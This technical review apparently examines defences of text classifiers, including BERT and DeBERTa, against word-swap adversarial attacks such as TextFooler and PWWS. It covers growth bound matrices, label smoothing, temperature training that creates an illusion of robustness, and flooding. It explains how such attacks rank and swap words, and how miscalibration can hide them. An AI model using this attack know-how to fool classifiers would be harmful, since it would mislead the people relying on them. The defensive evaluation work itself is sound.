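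|∂Fᵢ / ∂xⱼ| ≤ Mᵢⱼ

It follows that a shift δ can change output i by at most

Σ Mᵢⱼ · |δⱼ|, summed over j

Training minimises a weighted sum of the cross-entropy loss and all the entries of M. Bouri and Saoud derive M for three kinds of network: a CNN, an LSTM and S4, a state space model that carries information along a text through a series of linear updates. For a CNN, each entry is the largest absolute weight that can connect that input number to that output. For S4, M comes directly from products of the weight matrices. An LSTM's response depends on the current input, so the method calculates upper and lower limits for each step.

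The bound can be very loose. In the worked example, the score gap for "good" is 2.0 and the weights on the two embedding numbers are 4 and 3. Replacing "good" with "decent" changes the embedding by (−0.7, 0.4), so the bound allows a change of 4 × 0.7 + 3 × 0.4 = 4.0, which would be enough to flip the label. The real change is −2.8 + 1.2 = −1.6, because the two parts have opposite signs and partly cancel, so the classifier still labels the review correctly.

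A small matrix alone does not prove that a classifier is robust. For the CNN and the LSTM, the formula covers the layers that extract features from the text but not the final layer, which turns those features into class scores. Training with the penalty could in principle shrink the features and enlarge the final layer's weights, leaving the predictions as easy to change as before.

The penalty reduced Bouri and Saoud's measure of sensitivity. On IMDB, the sum of the entries fell from 96.5 to 45.3 for the LSTM, from 10,475 to 4,010 for the CNN and from 7,375 to 4,219 for S4.

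### Large gains against a known list

The table gives results for a CNN, with the IMDB figure before the one for Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions in ten topics. The genetic attack evolves altered texts much as IGA does. ASCC is the adversarial training method that searches the convex hull of a word's synonyms.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PWWS (%) | Under genetic attack (%) | Under PSO (%) |
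|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7 / 72.6 | 0.6 / 6.8 | 2.6 / 7.2 | 1.4 / 4.9 |
| ASCC | 84.8 / 69.0 | 74.0 / 58.4 | 75.5 / 59.6 | 74.5 / 58.5 |
| FTML | 88.1 / 69.4 | 81.1 / 65.1 | 81.4 / 65.1 | 81.1 / 65.0 |
| Growth bound matrix | 90.2 / 72.8 | 76.3 / 66.2 | 76.6 / 66.1 | 84.3 / 67.3 |

With either FTML or growth bound matrix regularisation, a classifier that had almost always failed under attack usually classified the attacked text correctly. Both methods beat ASCC without searching for adversarial examples. FTML lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 points for the CNN and LSTM on three datasets, while the growth bound matrix slightly raised the CNN's clean accuracy.

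Bouri and Saoud say that their growth bound matrix method improves on earlier defences by up to 8.8 points. Their figures for the other defences are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, but they leave out FTML. On IMDB, their method was less robust than FTML under PWWS and the genetic attack, and more robust under PSO. On Yahoo! Answers, it was slightly more robust than FTML with the CNN, but FTML did better against two of the three attacks with an LSTM.

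They also report a "certified" accuracy of 84.3% on IMDB. Certified accuracy should count only texts that the classifier provably labels correctly under every allowed alteration, but 84.3% is the accuracy they measured under the PSO attack. The same LSTM scored 76.8% under PWWS, so if PWWS made only allowed alterations, the certified accuracy can't be higher than 76.8%.

Bouri and Saoud's most striking result is for a classifier built on BERT. On 500 IMDB reviews, accuracy under TextFooler was 10.3% for ordinary BERT and 90.6% with the growth bound matrix penalty, only 1.5 points below clean accuracy. But they use BERT as an embedding layer underneath another network and derive no matrix for BERT itself, so the penalty doesn't limit how far a swapped word can change BERT's output. The result needs an independent test, because it is hard to see why the penalty should protect the system almost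 completely, especially since S4 reached only 52.6% under TextFooler with the same kind of penalty.

FTML's figures under the three attacks are almost identical, which suggests that the attacks had run out of useful substitutions. Yang and colleagues count a text as an adversarial example only if all its substitutes come from the synonym list used in training. Once FTML has moved the embeddings of those synonyms close together, a better search through the same list gains very little. An attacker with a different list could still find substitutes whose embeddings the training never moved. Formento and colleagues found that the lists behind different attacks overlap very little.

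Bouri and Saoud criticise other defences for assuming that the defender knows the attacker's synonyms, but they define robustness with the same list of up to eight neighbours. Their method depends less on that list, because the penalty for a CNN or S4 uses only the network's weights. They also say that the PWWS and PSO attacks take substitutes from their usual dictionaries. If so, the growth bound matrix was tested against a wider range of substitutes than FTML was, and the figures in the table are not directly comparable.

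In their later paper on fast adversarial training, Yang and colleagues themselves object that it is difficult to define all the synonyms an attacker might use. They switched to perturbing the embeddings using gradients, which requires no list of synonyms.

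## Is robustness gained by changing a classifier's confidence real?

Some of the gain is real, but often much less than a standard attack suggests. Most attacks on text use the classifier's confidence to decide which words to change. A defence can therefore stop an attack by hiding the classifier's confidence, even if the classifier is as easy to fool as before. In one experiment, training at a high temperature made a classifier look three times as robust, but about four-fifths of the gain disappeared when the researchers corrected for overconfidence. Label smoothing brings smaller gains that are more likely to be real.

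### Label smoothing and temperature

Label smoothing lowers the usual target of 100% for the correct label. With K classes and a smoothing strength α between 0 and 1, the target probabilities are

correct class: 1 − α + α/K, every other class: α/K

The loss is the sum over all classes of −(target) · ln(predicted probability), which is lowest when the predictions equal the targets. Adversarial label smoothing uses no adversarial examples, despite its name. It gives the correct class a target of 1 − α and gives the remaining α to the class that the classifier currently considers least likely.

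A raised training temperature T keeps the target at 100% but divides the raw scores z by T before softmax:

probability of class c = exp(z_c / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over all classes j

After training, the temperature normally goes back to 1.

The positive film review from earlier has raw scores of 2 and −1. This gap of 3 gives "positive" a probability of 95.3%.

- Label smoothing with α = 0.45 sets a target of 77.5%. The classifier is too confident, so training shrinks the gap towards ln(0.775 / 0.225) = 1.24.
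- Adversarial label smoothing with the same α sets a target of 55%, and the gap shrinks towards 0.20.
- At a temperature of 10, the gap counts as only 0.3 and the probability is 57.4%. Training widens the gap, which would have to reach 30 for the probability to return to 95.3%.

Label smoothing and a raised temperature therefore push the raw scores in opposite directions. When used at temperature 1, the smoothed classifier is less confident than an ordinary one. A gap of 30 between raw scores, however, gives a probability within one part in ten trillion of 100%.

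### Label smoothing under attack

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned BERT and two lighter variants, DistilBERT and ALBERT, using label smoothing with α = 0.45. (This is not the team that developed FTML.) They attacked 1,000 test texts from each dataset with TextFooler, BAE and SemAttack, which uses the classifier's gradients to choose word swaps. They also trained classifiers on one dataset and attacked them on another with the same labels. The table gives attack success rates against BERT, in per cent, without and with label smoothing.

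| Training data → test data | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 → SST-2 | 96.4 → 88.9 | 57.1 → 53.4 | 86.4 → 54.1 |
| AG News → AG News | 88.3 → 77.5 | 74.8 → 62.8 | 52.7 → 30.5 |
| Yelp → Yelp | 99.3 → 92.9 | 55.4 → 45.1 | 93.6 → 36.2 |
| SNLI → SNLI | 96.5 → 96.2 | 75.0 → 74.8 | 99.1 → 91.9 |
| SST-2 → Yelp | 99.6 → 98.3 | 63.7 → 60.7 | 95.8 → 68.2 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 94.8 → 92.8 | 82.6 → 80.7 | 99.7 → 98.8 |

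In the first four rows, clean accuracy changed by less than half a point. The TextFooler figures for SST-2 correspond to a rise in accuracy under attack from about 3% to 10%. The gains were mostly smaller on unfamiliar data, and on Rotten Tomatoes TextFooler's success rate fell by only half a point. Yang and colleagues write that smoothing helped against every attack on every dataset, but their appendix has exceptions. For example, BAE's success rate against ALBERT on SST-2 rose from 60.2% to 65.0%.

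Weaker smoothing (α = 0.1) worked almost as well as α = 0.45 against TextFooler on AG News (78.4%), but much less well on SST-2 (94.4%). Values above 0.45 did not improve results further. Smoothing also made the classifier less confident in its mistakes. On SST-2, its average confidence in the wrong label after a successful TextFooler attack fell from 78% to 64%.

The gains were far larger against SemAttack than against the two attacks that use only the classifier's output. A second gradient-based attack showed the same pattern, and its success rate on AG News fell from 98.6% to 68.9%. This pattern is a reason for caution about the gains. On Yelp, TextFooler still found adversarial examples for 93% of the reviews that the smoothed classifier had classified correctly. SemAttack may have missed such examples partly because smoothing disrupted its search, although the two attacks also allow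 different substitutes.

### A gain without a single changed prediction

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed how misleading confidence can be in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They fine-tuned DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes in the ordinary way, then divided its raw scores by a very small temperature. Dividing every score by the same number changed no prediction, as with the image classifiers that Walter and colleagues rescaled.

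Rescaling raised DeBERTa's average confidence on unaltered text from 97.1% to 99.98%. Its accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug, the misspelling attack. On AG News, accuracy under TextFooler rose from 31.6% to 84.8%. None of these accuracy gains can be real, because any text that fools the original classifier also fools the rescaled one.

The attack fails because it can no longer rank words by importance. Suppose the score gap for a review is 3, deleting "riveting" lowers it to 2, and deleting "film" lowers it to 2.9. At temperature 1, the confidence falls from 95.3% to 88.1% without "riveting" and to 94.8% without "film", so TextFooler tries "riveting" first. At temperature 0.1, the three gaps become 30, 20 and 29. In the 32-bit arithmetic that most classifiers use, all three probabilities round to exactly 100%, so TextFooler ranks the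 two words as equally unimportant. The same thing happens when the attack compares substitutes.

With two classes and exact arithmetic, TextFooler would rank a text's words in the same order at any temperature, because the deletion that most narrows the gap between the two logits always lowers confidence the most. Rounding is therefore the likely cause of the failure on Rotten Tomatoes. With more than two classes, temperature can change the ranking even without rounding.

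To check that the signal was lost, Raina and colleagues compared TextFooler's word rankings for the original and rescaled classifiers. The average rank correlation was only 0.29, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

Extreme underconfidence can have a similar effect. When Raina and colleagues used a very large temperature instead, the average confidence on Rotten Tomatoes fell to 50.00007%. Accuracy under TextFooler rose to only 21.0% on that dataset but reached 59.2% on AG News.

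### Correcting the temperature before the attack

The remedy is to undo the rescaling before running the attack.

1. Find the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a labelled set of unaltered texts.
2. Make a copy of the classifier that divides its raw scores by this temperature.
3. Attack the copy.
4. Give the altered texts to the original classifier and count its errors.

Every altered text that fools the copy also fools the original, because the two always choose the same label. For the artificially overconfident DeBERTa, this correction lowered accuracy under TextFooler back to its original 17.8%.

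The correction did not work on the underconfident version, whose accuracy stayed at 21.9%. Raina and colleagues therefore searched directly for the temperature at which an attack does the most damage. They ran DeepWordBug on validation texts at different temperatures and used a standard numerical search to narrow the range. The search also brought accuracy down to 17.8%, but it takes much longer because each temperature requires a new round of attacks.

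Both corrections require the raw scores, or probabilities precise enough to recover them. An attacker who sees only rounded probabilities may be unable to apply them, so extreme confidence could hinder some real attacks. Such an attacker could instead reuse altered texts prepared on an ordinary classifier, but these are less effective. Under TextFooler, they lowered the accuracy of one overconfident classifier only to 52.5%, while the corrected attack lowered it to 18.4%. But the owner could hide the probabilities just as well, without special training, by publishing only the predicted label.

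### Accidental overconfidence

Someone training a classifier can make it overconfident without intending to. Raina and colleagues noticed this with Danskin's descent direction (DDi), a form of adversarial training from image research. PGD training lowers the loss on one shift of each text, which may raise the loss on another. DDi finds several shifts and combines their gradients into an update that should reduce the loss on all of them. It then divides the combined gradient by its length.

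That last step, gradient normalisation, caused the overconfidence. Gradients normally shrink as the classifier fits its training texts, so the scores stop moving apart. Normalisation probably prevents this by giving every gradient the same length, which keeps the scores moving apart. Gradient clipping, a common technique that shortens only the gradients above a limit, did not cause overconfidence.

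The table shows DeBERTa's average confidence on unaltered Rotten Tomatoes texts and its accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent.

| Training | Confidence | Accuracy, uncorrected | Accuracy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.1 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Ordinary, normalised | 99.96 | 47.2 | 18.8 |
| PGD | 97.6 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| PGD, normalised | 99.96 | 58.0 | 17.7 |
| ASCC | 97.5 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
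| ASCC, normalised | 99.97 | 54.3 | 15.1 |
| DDi | 99.97 | 56.5 | 18.4 |

After the correction, the classifier trained with normalised PGD was no more robust to TextFooler than the undefended classifier, although the uncorrected figures suggested that its robustness had tripled. The correction barely changed the results for the versions without normalisation, so their modest gains, such as PGD's 2 points under TextFooler and 6 under PWWS, don't come from extreme confidence.

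The corrected figures for normalised ASCC match those for plain ASCC to two decimal places under all four attacks. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to agree so closely, so one set of figures may be a copy of the other.

DDi did provide some real robustness when its search for shifts took seven steps instead of three. Its accuracy under PWWS was then 31.2% after correction, compared with 20.4% for ordinary training.

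### What a raised training temperature adds

Rescaling a finished classifier's confidence adds no real robustness, but raising the temperature during training leads to different weights. Raina and colleagues hoped this would make the classifier harder to attack in a way an attacker couldn't undo. They trained DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes at a temperature of 200, with gradient normalisation to limit the loss of clean accuracy.

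Accuracy under TextFooler was 56.6% before the correction and 26.8% after it. Training at temperature 1 gave a corrected accuracy of 18.8%, so the real gain was 8 points, about a fifth of the apparent one. Clean accuracy fell by one point. The result is rather uncertain, because the three training runs at the higher temperature had a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

The next table gives corrected accuracy (%) under TextFooler for all six datasets, with the training temperature in brackets. In CoLA, the classifier judges whether a sentence is grammatical, and in Emotion it sorts tweets into six emotions.

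| Dataset | Temperature 1 | Raised | Raised further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 18.8 | 23.2 (10) | 26.8 (200) |
| CoLA | 5.4 | 9.2 (10) | 9.0 (100) |
| MRPC | 38.8 | 43.9 (10) | 31.9 (50) |
| QNLI | 20.7 | 18.9 (10) | 23.5 (50) |
| Emotion | 6.5 | 6.4 (20) | 11.8 (200) |
| AG News | 29.5 | 29.1 (1.5) | 23.5 (20) |

The best temperature differs widely between datasets. On Emotion, the gain at a temperature of 200 came with a 7-point loss of clean accuracy, and on AG News, a large dataset, raising the temperature made the classifier less robust. But when Raina and colleagues trained on only 10,000 AG News texts, a temperature of 10 raised accuracy under TextFooler from 32.3% to 38.3%. They don't know why the full dataset behaves differently. On each dataset, the temperatures that helped against one attack mostly helped against the others, so a trainer could tune the temperature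 with a single attack.

Raina and colleagues suggest that a high temperature forces the raw scores further apart, so an attacker has to move them further to change the label. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which word swaps fool the classifier.

A better explanation may be that a high temperature spreads training more evenly over the texts. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (Xuan, Yang and Li, 2025) makes this argument for images. The influence of a text on its raw scores is proportional to one minus the probability of its correct label. At temperature 1, a text on the decision boundary has about ten times as much influence as one with a score gap of 3, but at temperature 10 it has only 1.2 times as much. At a high temperature, the classifier therefore keeps enlarging the margins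 of texts it already gets right. The difference fades as the scores grow to match the temperature, so the benefit may depend on how long training lasts.

### Combining temperature with adversarial training

Raina and colleagues also combined a training temperature of 200 with four kinds of adversarial training. The table shows the corrected accuracy (%) under attack on Rotten Tomatoes of models trained at temperature 1 and models trained at 200.

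| Training | TextFooler | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 18.8 → 26.8 | 21.4 → 31.5 | 21.1 → 35.2 |
| PGD | 17.7 → 24.6 | 25.2 → 31.5 | 25.7 → 31.8 |
| FreeLB | 19.5 → 25.2 | 24.6 → 30.0 | 24.5 → 31.5 |
| ASCC | 15.1 → 27.4 | 23.5 → 30.9 | 26.8 → 33.5 |
| One-off augmentation with DeepWordBug | 22.4 → 26.9 | 26.1 → 31.4 | 37.4 → 36.4 |

They call the two approaches complementary because the higher temperature improved every kind of adversarial training against every attack it had not trained on. But adversarial training added almost nothing to a high temperature. Under PWWS, for instance, PGD alone gained 4 points, temperature alone gained 10, and the two together gained 10. On these figures, the two approaches are substitutes, and anyone who has already raised the temperature has little reason to add PGD or FreeLB.

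Another test suggests the opposite. Augmentation doubles the training set and therefore the number of weight updates. When Raina and colleagues halved the updates to match ordinary training, the augmented classifier at the high temperature scored 37.0% under PWWS and 43.0% under DeepWordBug, well above the scores with high temperature alone. The augmented classifier had trained on examples from DeepWordBug but not from PWWS. The PWWS result had a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so it needs repeating.

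On Emotion, a temperature of 20 improved every kind of adversarial training by at most 3 points under TextFooler. It also lowered the augmented classifier's score by 6 points under DeepWordBug, the attack it had trained on.

Xuan and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images, raising the temperature in the loss on unaltered images and keeping it at 1 in the loss on attacked ones. At a temperature of 70, accuracy under PGD rose from 42.6% to 49.2% and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points. At 10, accuracy under PGD was slightly lower than at 1. They describe these experiments as preliminary and did not correct the temperature before the attack.

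### The largest benchmark

The strongest published results for temperature training come from Wang and Lin. They compared seven existing defences and one of their own on BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and BGE-M3, choosing defences that need no list of synonyms and no change to the model's structure. They fixed the training temperature at 10 and attacked whole test sets, whereas many studies attack only a sample. The table shows accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2, in per cent.

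| Defence | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 7.8 | 8.6 |
| FreeLB | 8.6 | 6.4 | 10.3 |
| PGD | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| TAVAT | 10.7 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| Label smoothing | 12.3 | 11.6 | 22.2 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 15.5 | 23.5 | 15.8 |
| Raised temperature | 41.6 | 45.6 | 55.0 |
| Raised temperature, adjusted for each text | 43.3 | 48.9 | 56.1 |

Their own method, in the last row, sets the temperature to 10 plus half the entropy of the prediction. The entropy of a two-class prediction is at most 0.69, so the temperature varies only between 10 and 10.35. A variation this small is unlikely to explain a gain of 1 to 3 points.

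Raising the temperature hardly changed clean accuracy and appears to work several times better as a defence than adversarial training. Wang and Lin say that it works by countering the illusion of robustness that Raina and colleagues described. But training at a high temperature can create that illusion, and it is the correction before the attack that removes it. Wang and Lin describe running both attacks with default settings and mention no such correction.

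If Wang and Lin used the high temperature only in training, as the method's name suggests, their classifiers may be very overconfident. A classifier trained at temperature 10 needs score gaps ten times as wide as one trained at temperature 1 to reach the same loss. When it is then run at temperature 1, those gaps can produce probabilities that round to 100%, and TextFooler can no longer see the changes in confidence it uses to choose word swaps. The degree of overconfidence would depend on how far the scores separated in four epochs, and Wang and Lin don't report their classifiers' confidence.

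This has already happened with image classifiers. In defensive distillation, a network trains at a high temperature on the probabilities that another network produced at the same temperature, and then runs at a temperature of 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that training at a temperature of 100 raised the average total size of the raw scores from 5.8 to 482. An existing attack succeeded against these networks 0.45% of the time. After they divided the scores by the temperature and made two smaller changes to the attack, it succeeded 96.4% of the time.

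Xuan and colleagues' image results show similar warning signs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 at a temperature of 50 had 93.0% accuracy under PGD, up from zero and almost equal to its clean accuracy. Its accuracy was only 36.1% under another attack, and it had no protection against attacks aimed at a particular wrong class. They attacked at temperature 1 to avoid weakening the gradients, but at that temperature the network's large scores can make the gradients vanish.

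The best available check for text is to compare Wang and Lin's figures with the corrected ones from Raina and colleagues. Both teams trained the same three kinds of model on Rotten Tomatoes at a temperature of 10. The table shows percentage accuracy under TextFooler at training temperatures of 1 and 10.

| Model | Wang and Lin, no correction described | Raina and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|
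| BERT | 3.9 → 35.3 | 21.0 → 25.9 |
| RoBERTa | 6.8 → 42.4 | 17.0 → 22.0 |
| DeBERTa | 9.9 → 47.8 | 18.8 → 23.2 |

The gains are 31 to 38 points in one study and 4 to 5 in the other. The undefended classifiers also differ a great deal between the studies, for reasons that neither paper explains, so the difference in gains does not directly measure how much of the robustness is illusory. But most of Wang and Lin's gain is probably not real. Attacking their classifiers again after rescaling the scores would show whether it is.

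Wang and Lin also count the queries each attack needed, and treat a higher number as a sign of robustness. On SST-2, temperature training raised TextBugger's average number of queries against BERT from 41 to 96, while no other defence raised it above 47. However, an attack that has lost the signal that guides it also makes more queries, because it works through the whole text without finding a useful change.

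The gains from label smoothing, 4 to 14 points on SST-2, are more likely to be real, because smoothing makes a classifier only mildly underconfident and a mild change of temperature doesn't affect TextFooler's choices on a two-class task. Smoothing could still disrupt an attack in ways that rescaling wouldn't reveal.

### Checks for a robustness comparison

A comparison of defences needs several checks before its figures can support a ranking.

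1. Correct the temperature. Rescale every classifier, including the undefended one, before attacking it. Try a few other temperatures as well and report the lowest accuracy.
2. Report confidence on unaltered and attacked texts. An average close to 100%, or to an equal split between the classes, is a warning sign. A moderate change is not, because real robustness can also affect confidence. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training safety filters to treat paraphrases alike reduced their calibration error by up to 40%.
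3. Use attacks that rely on different information. If a gradient-based attack does much worse than one that sees only the output, its search may be failing.
4. Adapt the attack to the defence. Carlini and Wagner advise researchers to find out why an attack fails, since a small modification may be enough to make it work again.
5. Match the training. Give each method the same number of weight updates, repeat each run with several random seeds, and report clean accuracy, since a high temperature can reduce it.

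## Do loss floors, dropout and weight decay help adversarial training?

Flooding helps in one limited way. It stops the loss on attacked test data from rising as adversarial training continues, which dropout and weight decay don't do without making the classifier worse. But researchers measured that loss using attacks that slightly shift the word vectors. Against attacks that swap real words, adding flooding has helped one kind of adversarial training a little, harmed another and made little difference to a third. The experiments also don't compare flooding with its simplest alternative, stopping training earlier.

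### Robust overfitting

An image classifier can usually keep training long after it fits every training image without getting worse on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that with adversarial training, accuracy on attacked test images falls if training continues too long. On CIFAR-10, test accuracy under PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. On ImageNet, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. They called this robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked test data rises while the loss on attacked training data keeps falling. Larger networks were more robust overall, but they overfitted too. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that robust overfitting is worse when the attack may change the images more.

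Zhu and Rao looked for the same problem in language models. They trained BERT on SST-2 for 100 epochs with FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, taking ten gradient steps to find each shift, and measured the loss under a ten-step PGD attack. With all three methods, the loss on attacked training sentences fell almost to zero within a few epochs, while the loss on attacked test sentences rose from the start. BERT therefore seems to overfit sooner than the image classifiers, perhaps because a pretrained model can fit a small training set quickly. Zhu and Rao saw similar curves on AG News and with DeBERTa.

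### The case for memorisation

Zhu and Rao attacked the training sentences again to find out what the classifiers had learned. PGD starts from a random point, so a new attack may not find the shifts the classifier trained on. The FreeLB and TAVAT classifiers still had a low loss and classified nearly all the sentences correctly. InfoBERT's loss rose slowly but stayed below 0.8. But when the attack took more than ten steps, the loss on training sentences rose sharply. Zhu and Rao conclude that the classifier memorises the adversarial training data and fits the attack used in training.

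The new attack may have found nearly the same shifts as before, because its random start had a magnitude of only 0.02, while ten steps of 0.01 can move the embeddings by up to 0.1 along the gradient. The experiment shows that the classifier is more robust around training sentences than around test sentences, but not whether it memorised particular shifts or just fitted the training sentences very closely.

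The step size also explains why extra steps did so much damage. Zhu and Rao allowed shifts of length 1, but ten small steps never get near that limit. Each extra step can therefore lengthen the shift, and 30 steps can move the embeddings three times as far as in training.

Test loss can rise without the classifier making more mistakes. Suppose a classifier gets 80% of attacked test sentences right, with the correct label ahead by 2 in raw score, and gets the other 20% wrong by the same margin. Its average loss is 0.53. If further training multiplies every raw score by five, the loss rises to 2.0, although no prediction has changed. On training sentences that the classifier gets right by a margin of 2, the loss falls from 0.13 to almost zero. This combination of falling training loss and rising test loss looks like robust overfitting, even though the classifier is no easier to fool.

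Ordinary fine-tuning can produce a similar pattern. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes language models whose test perplexity, which rises with the loss, increases rapidly while their test accuracy stays stable. The paper links this to worse calibration and robustness, so a rising loss may still be a warning sign. Zhu and Rao don't show how the test loss changes when BERT is trained and tested on unaltered sentences, so their curves can't separate the effect of adversarial training from ordinary overconfidence.

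The cause of robust overfitting is also unsettled for images. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) links it to memorisation, but *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* (2026) calls existing explanations unsatisfactory and relates the problem to the learning rate. *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) also names the learning rate, along with momentum and limited training data. It reports that Muon, a newer optimiser, speeds up early progress but doesn't prevent robust overfitting.

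### Adding dropout or weight decay

If the classifier is memorising, a regulariser that makes memorisation harder should help. Zhu and Rao first added more dropout to FreeLB. Within the range 10% to 40%, higher dropout rates lowered the test loss under PGD, but they also lowered accuracy under PGD, and the loss still rose from epoch to epoch.

At dropout rates of 70% to 90%, the test loss finally fell during training, but accuracy stayed low. The loss was about 0.7 or more, while a two-class classifier that always gives both labels 50% has a loss of 0.69. BERT had hardly learned the task with so much of the network switched off, so the falling loss doesn't show that dropout cures robust overfitting.

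Weight decay did no better. Zhu and Rao tried strengths from 0.01 to 100, and the test loss kept rising. Strengths of 5 and 10 reduced it somewhat in later epochs, but stronger decay made it worse overall. Small values hardly affected accuracy under PGD, and large ones lowered it. One possible reason is that weight decay pulls the weights towards zero and away from the values BERT learned in pretraining.

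### Adding flooding

Flooding worked much better against PGD. With a flood level of 0.1, the test loss stayed low through 100 epochs of training with FreeLB, TAVAT or InfoBERT, and accuracy under PGD improved. DeBERTa showed the same pattern over ten epochs on AG News. Zhu and Rao also tried flood levels between 0 and 0.5 for FreeLB on SST-2, and the test loss was lowest at 0.2. Higher levels also reduced accuracy on the training data, which supports their view that flooding stops the classifier from memorising every attacked sentence.

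Flooding can stop the rise in test loss just by limiting the classifier's confidence, which explains part of the flatter curve. A training loss of 0.1 corresponds to about 90% confidence in the correct label, or a score gap of 2.2. If the classifier in the earlier example had gaps of that size on test sentences, its loss would be 0.54 and could not reach 2.0 unless the gaps grew. The improvement in accuracy under PGD is better evidence that flooding also changes which sentences the classifier gets right.

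*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) had already added flooding to single-step adversarial training for images, to try to prevent catastrophic overfitting.

### When the attacker changes words

The PGD attack in these experiments was mild. BERT trained with FreeLB kept roughly 76% to 84% accuracy under it, but only 8.94% under TextFooler. The table shows Zhu and Rao's results for accuracy under TextFooler, in per cent. The flood level is 0.1 except in the first row, where the range covers three lower levels.

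| Training | BERT on SST-2, no flooding | BERT on SST-2, flooding | DeBERTa on AG News, no flooding | DeBERTa on AG News, flooding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.00 | 4.13 to 7.49 | 12.6 | Not tested |
| FreeLB | 8.94 | 11.93 | 26.0 | 26.6 |
| TAVAT | 14.56 | 11.24 | 25.6 | 21.1 |
| InfoBERT | 6.31 | 6.77 | 27.5 | 29.5 |

On SST-2, flooding helped FreeLB about as much as it hurt TAVAT, so the average change across the three methods was almost zero. On AG News, flooding lowered the average by 0.6 points. TAVAT without flooding was the most robust classifier on SST-2, and InfoBERT with flooding was the most robust on AG News.

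With flooding, all three methods gained between 0.3 and 1.0 points of clean accuracy on SST-2. On AG News, FreeLB lost 0.5 points and InfoBERT gained 1.0. The AG News figure for TAVAT with flooding, 93.58%, is probably a copying error, because it is identical to the SST-2 figure and every other AG News figure has a zero in the second decimal place.

Zhu and Rao tested on 872 SST-2 sentences, so some of these differences could be chance. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of sentences, the standard error of their difference is

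√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ]

Chance alone produces a difference of more than two standard errors about one time in twenty.

| Method | Sentences correct under attack | Change (points) | Standard error | Change ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 78 → 104 | +2.99 | 1.46 | 2.0 |
| TAVAT | 127 → 98 | −3.32 | 1.60 | −2.1 |
| InfoBERT | 55 → 59 | +0.46 | 1.18 | 0.4 |

The gain for FreeLB and the loss for TAVAT are both borderline. The formula treats the two samples as independent, although both classifiers were tested on the same 872 sentences. If both classifiers tend to withstand attacks on the same sentences, the true sampling error is smaller than the formula gives.

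The rounding of the AG News figures suggests that Zhu and Rao attacked 1,000 texts. If so, TAVAT's decline with flooding on AG News is 2.4 standard errors, while the gains for FreeLB and InfoBERT are 0.3 and 1.0. TAVAT did worse with flooding on both datasets, which the choice of test texts can't easily explain. FreeLB's benefit from flooding almost disappeared on the second dataset.

Sampling error also leaves out the randomness of training, and Zhu and Rao trained each classifier only once. Their later paper with other colleagues, *Adaptive Adversarial Training for Balancing Model Robustness and Standard Performance* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), gives some idea of how much the results can vary. It again attacked BERT on SST-2 with TextFooler. Ordinary BERT scored 8.14%, FreeLB 9.98%, TAVAT 11.93% and InfoBERT 10.89%. These scores differ from the earlier ones by 1.0 to 4.6 points, about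 as much as flooding had changed them. The new study used larger adversarial steps, but that can't explain the change for ordinary BERT, which is trained without them.

### A test with four classifiers

Comparing FreeLB with and without flooding shows whether flooding helps FreeLB. It doesn't show whether the two methods work better together than their separate effects would suggest. That also requires a classifier trained with flooding alone and one trained with neither method. For any two methods A and B, the interaction is

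both − A alone − B alone + neither

If the interaction is zero, the gains add up. A positive interaction means the combination gains more than the sum of the separate gains, and a negative one means it gains less, even if it still beats each method alone.

For PGD training and a raised temperature, the PWWS results of Raina and colleagues on Rotten Tomatoes give an interaction of

31.5 − 25.2 − 31.5 + 21.4 = −3.8

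For flooding, one of the four figures is missing. Zhu and Rao used a flood level of 0.1 when they combined it with adversarial training, but tested flooding alone only at lower levels. If F stands for the unknown accuracy with flooding alone at 0.1, the interaction with FreeLB is

11.93 − 8.94 − F + 7.00 = 9.99 − F

The same calculation gives 3.68 − F for TAVAT and 7.46 − F for InfoBERT. The next table shows the results for three values of F. Two are the lowest and highest values that Zhu and Rao measured at other levels. The third, 11.46%, assumes that flooding alone gains as much as Flooding-X did in the 2025 study.

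| Method | F = 4.13 | F = 7.49 | F = 11.46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | +5.9 | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| TAVAT | −0.5 | −3.8 | −7.8 |
| InfoBERT | +3.3 | 0.0 | −4.0 |

An interaction has a larger standard error than a single difference because all four figures contribute to it. For FreeLB with F at 7.49%, the standard error is 1.9 points, so an interaction of 2.5 points is only 1.3 standard errors from zero. TAVAT's interaction is negative for every value of F in the table, but at 4.13% it could easily be due to chance.

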